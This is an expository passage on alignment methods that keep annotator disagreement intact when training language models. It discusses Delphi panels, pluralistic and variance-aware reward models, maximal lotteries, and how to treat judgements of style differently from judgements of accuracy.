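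Developers can also collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues point out that a single comparison per annotator cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly divided between strong preferences, because both produce a 50:50 split. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart. First-round Delphi ratings can also show the difference, since members of an indifferent panel might all rate an item 5, while those of a divided panel give it 2s and 8s. Feedback would move the divided panel toward 5 and make it look more indifferent than it is.

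Several methods are designed to preserve disagreement in the trained system. Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into two parts, one controlling how varied the answers are and the other how close they stay to the starting model. At one setting, a 60:40 preference produces answers in the same ratio, apart from any bias in the starting model. In practice, the method worked best between this setting and the usual one, because too much variety reduced the quality of the answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposed a different penalty with the same aim, for requests with no single correct answer.

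*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* instead trains several reward models that together reproduce the split in people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer the blunt answer, about 60% of the reward models would score it higher. The developer doesn't have to divide people into groups beforehand, and each reward model can represent a coherent point of view. A system built this way could show users several answers, or use the reward model that best fits a user's stated preferences. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring a system to each user could reinforce people's existing views.

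*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps one reward model but has it predict an average and a spread, and tests this approach on four datasets in which annotators disagreed. All such methods depend on ratings that show the real disagreement. In the earlier panel of ten, a pull of 0.5 halved the standard deviation, so a model that learned the second-round spread would treat the item as much less controversial than people found it.

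Some methods preserve less disagreement than their names or descriptions suggest. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which handle cycles well by choosing a mixture of answers when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But when there are only two answers and 51% of people prefer one of them, a maximal lottery chooses that answer every time, which leaves the other 49% with no protection.

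The evaluation that Pan and colleagues use for their calculated consensus has a similar limit. When annotators disagree strongly on an example, it gives the best score to a model that assigns each answer a probability of 50%. Such a model avoids overconfidence, but if the annotators split 70:30, the evaluation penalises a model that reproduces that split.

Even an accurate split is not always the right target. A model that matches the public's divided tastes in tone may serve more people than one that always uses the majority's favourite. But a model that gives the wrong medication dose 40% of the time, because 40% of annotators preferred it, would be dangerous. Coyne therefore recommends separating judgements about style, offensiveness, accuracy and political controversy, and training on each according to the annotators' role in it. The developer would then have to decide how much each kind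 of judgement counts when they conflict. Coyne points out that this decision raises the same question, since it too could come from the designers, from evidence or from people with the authority to make it.
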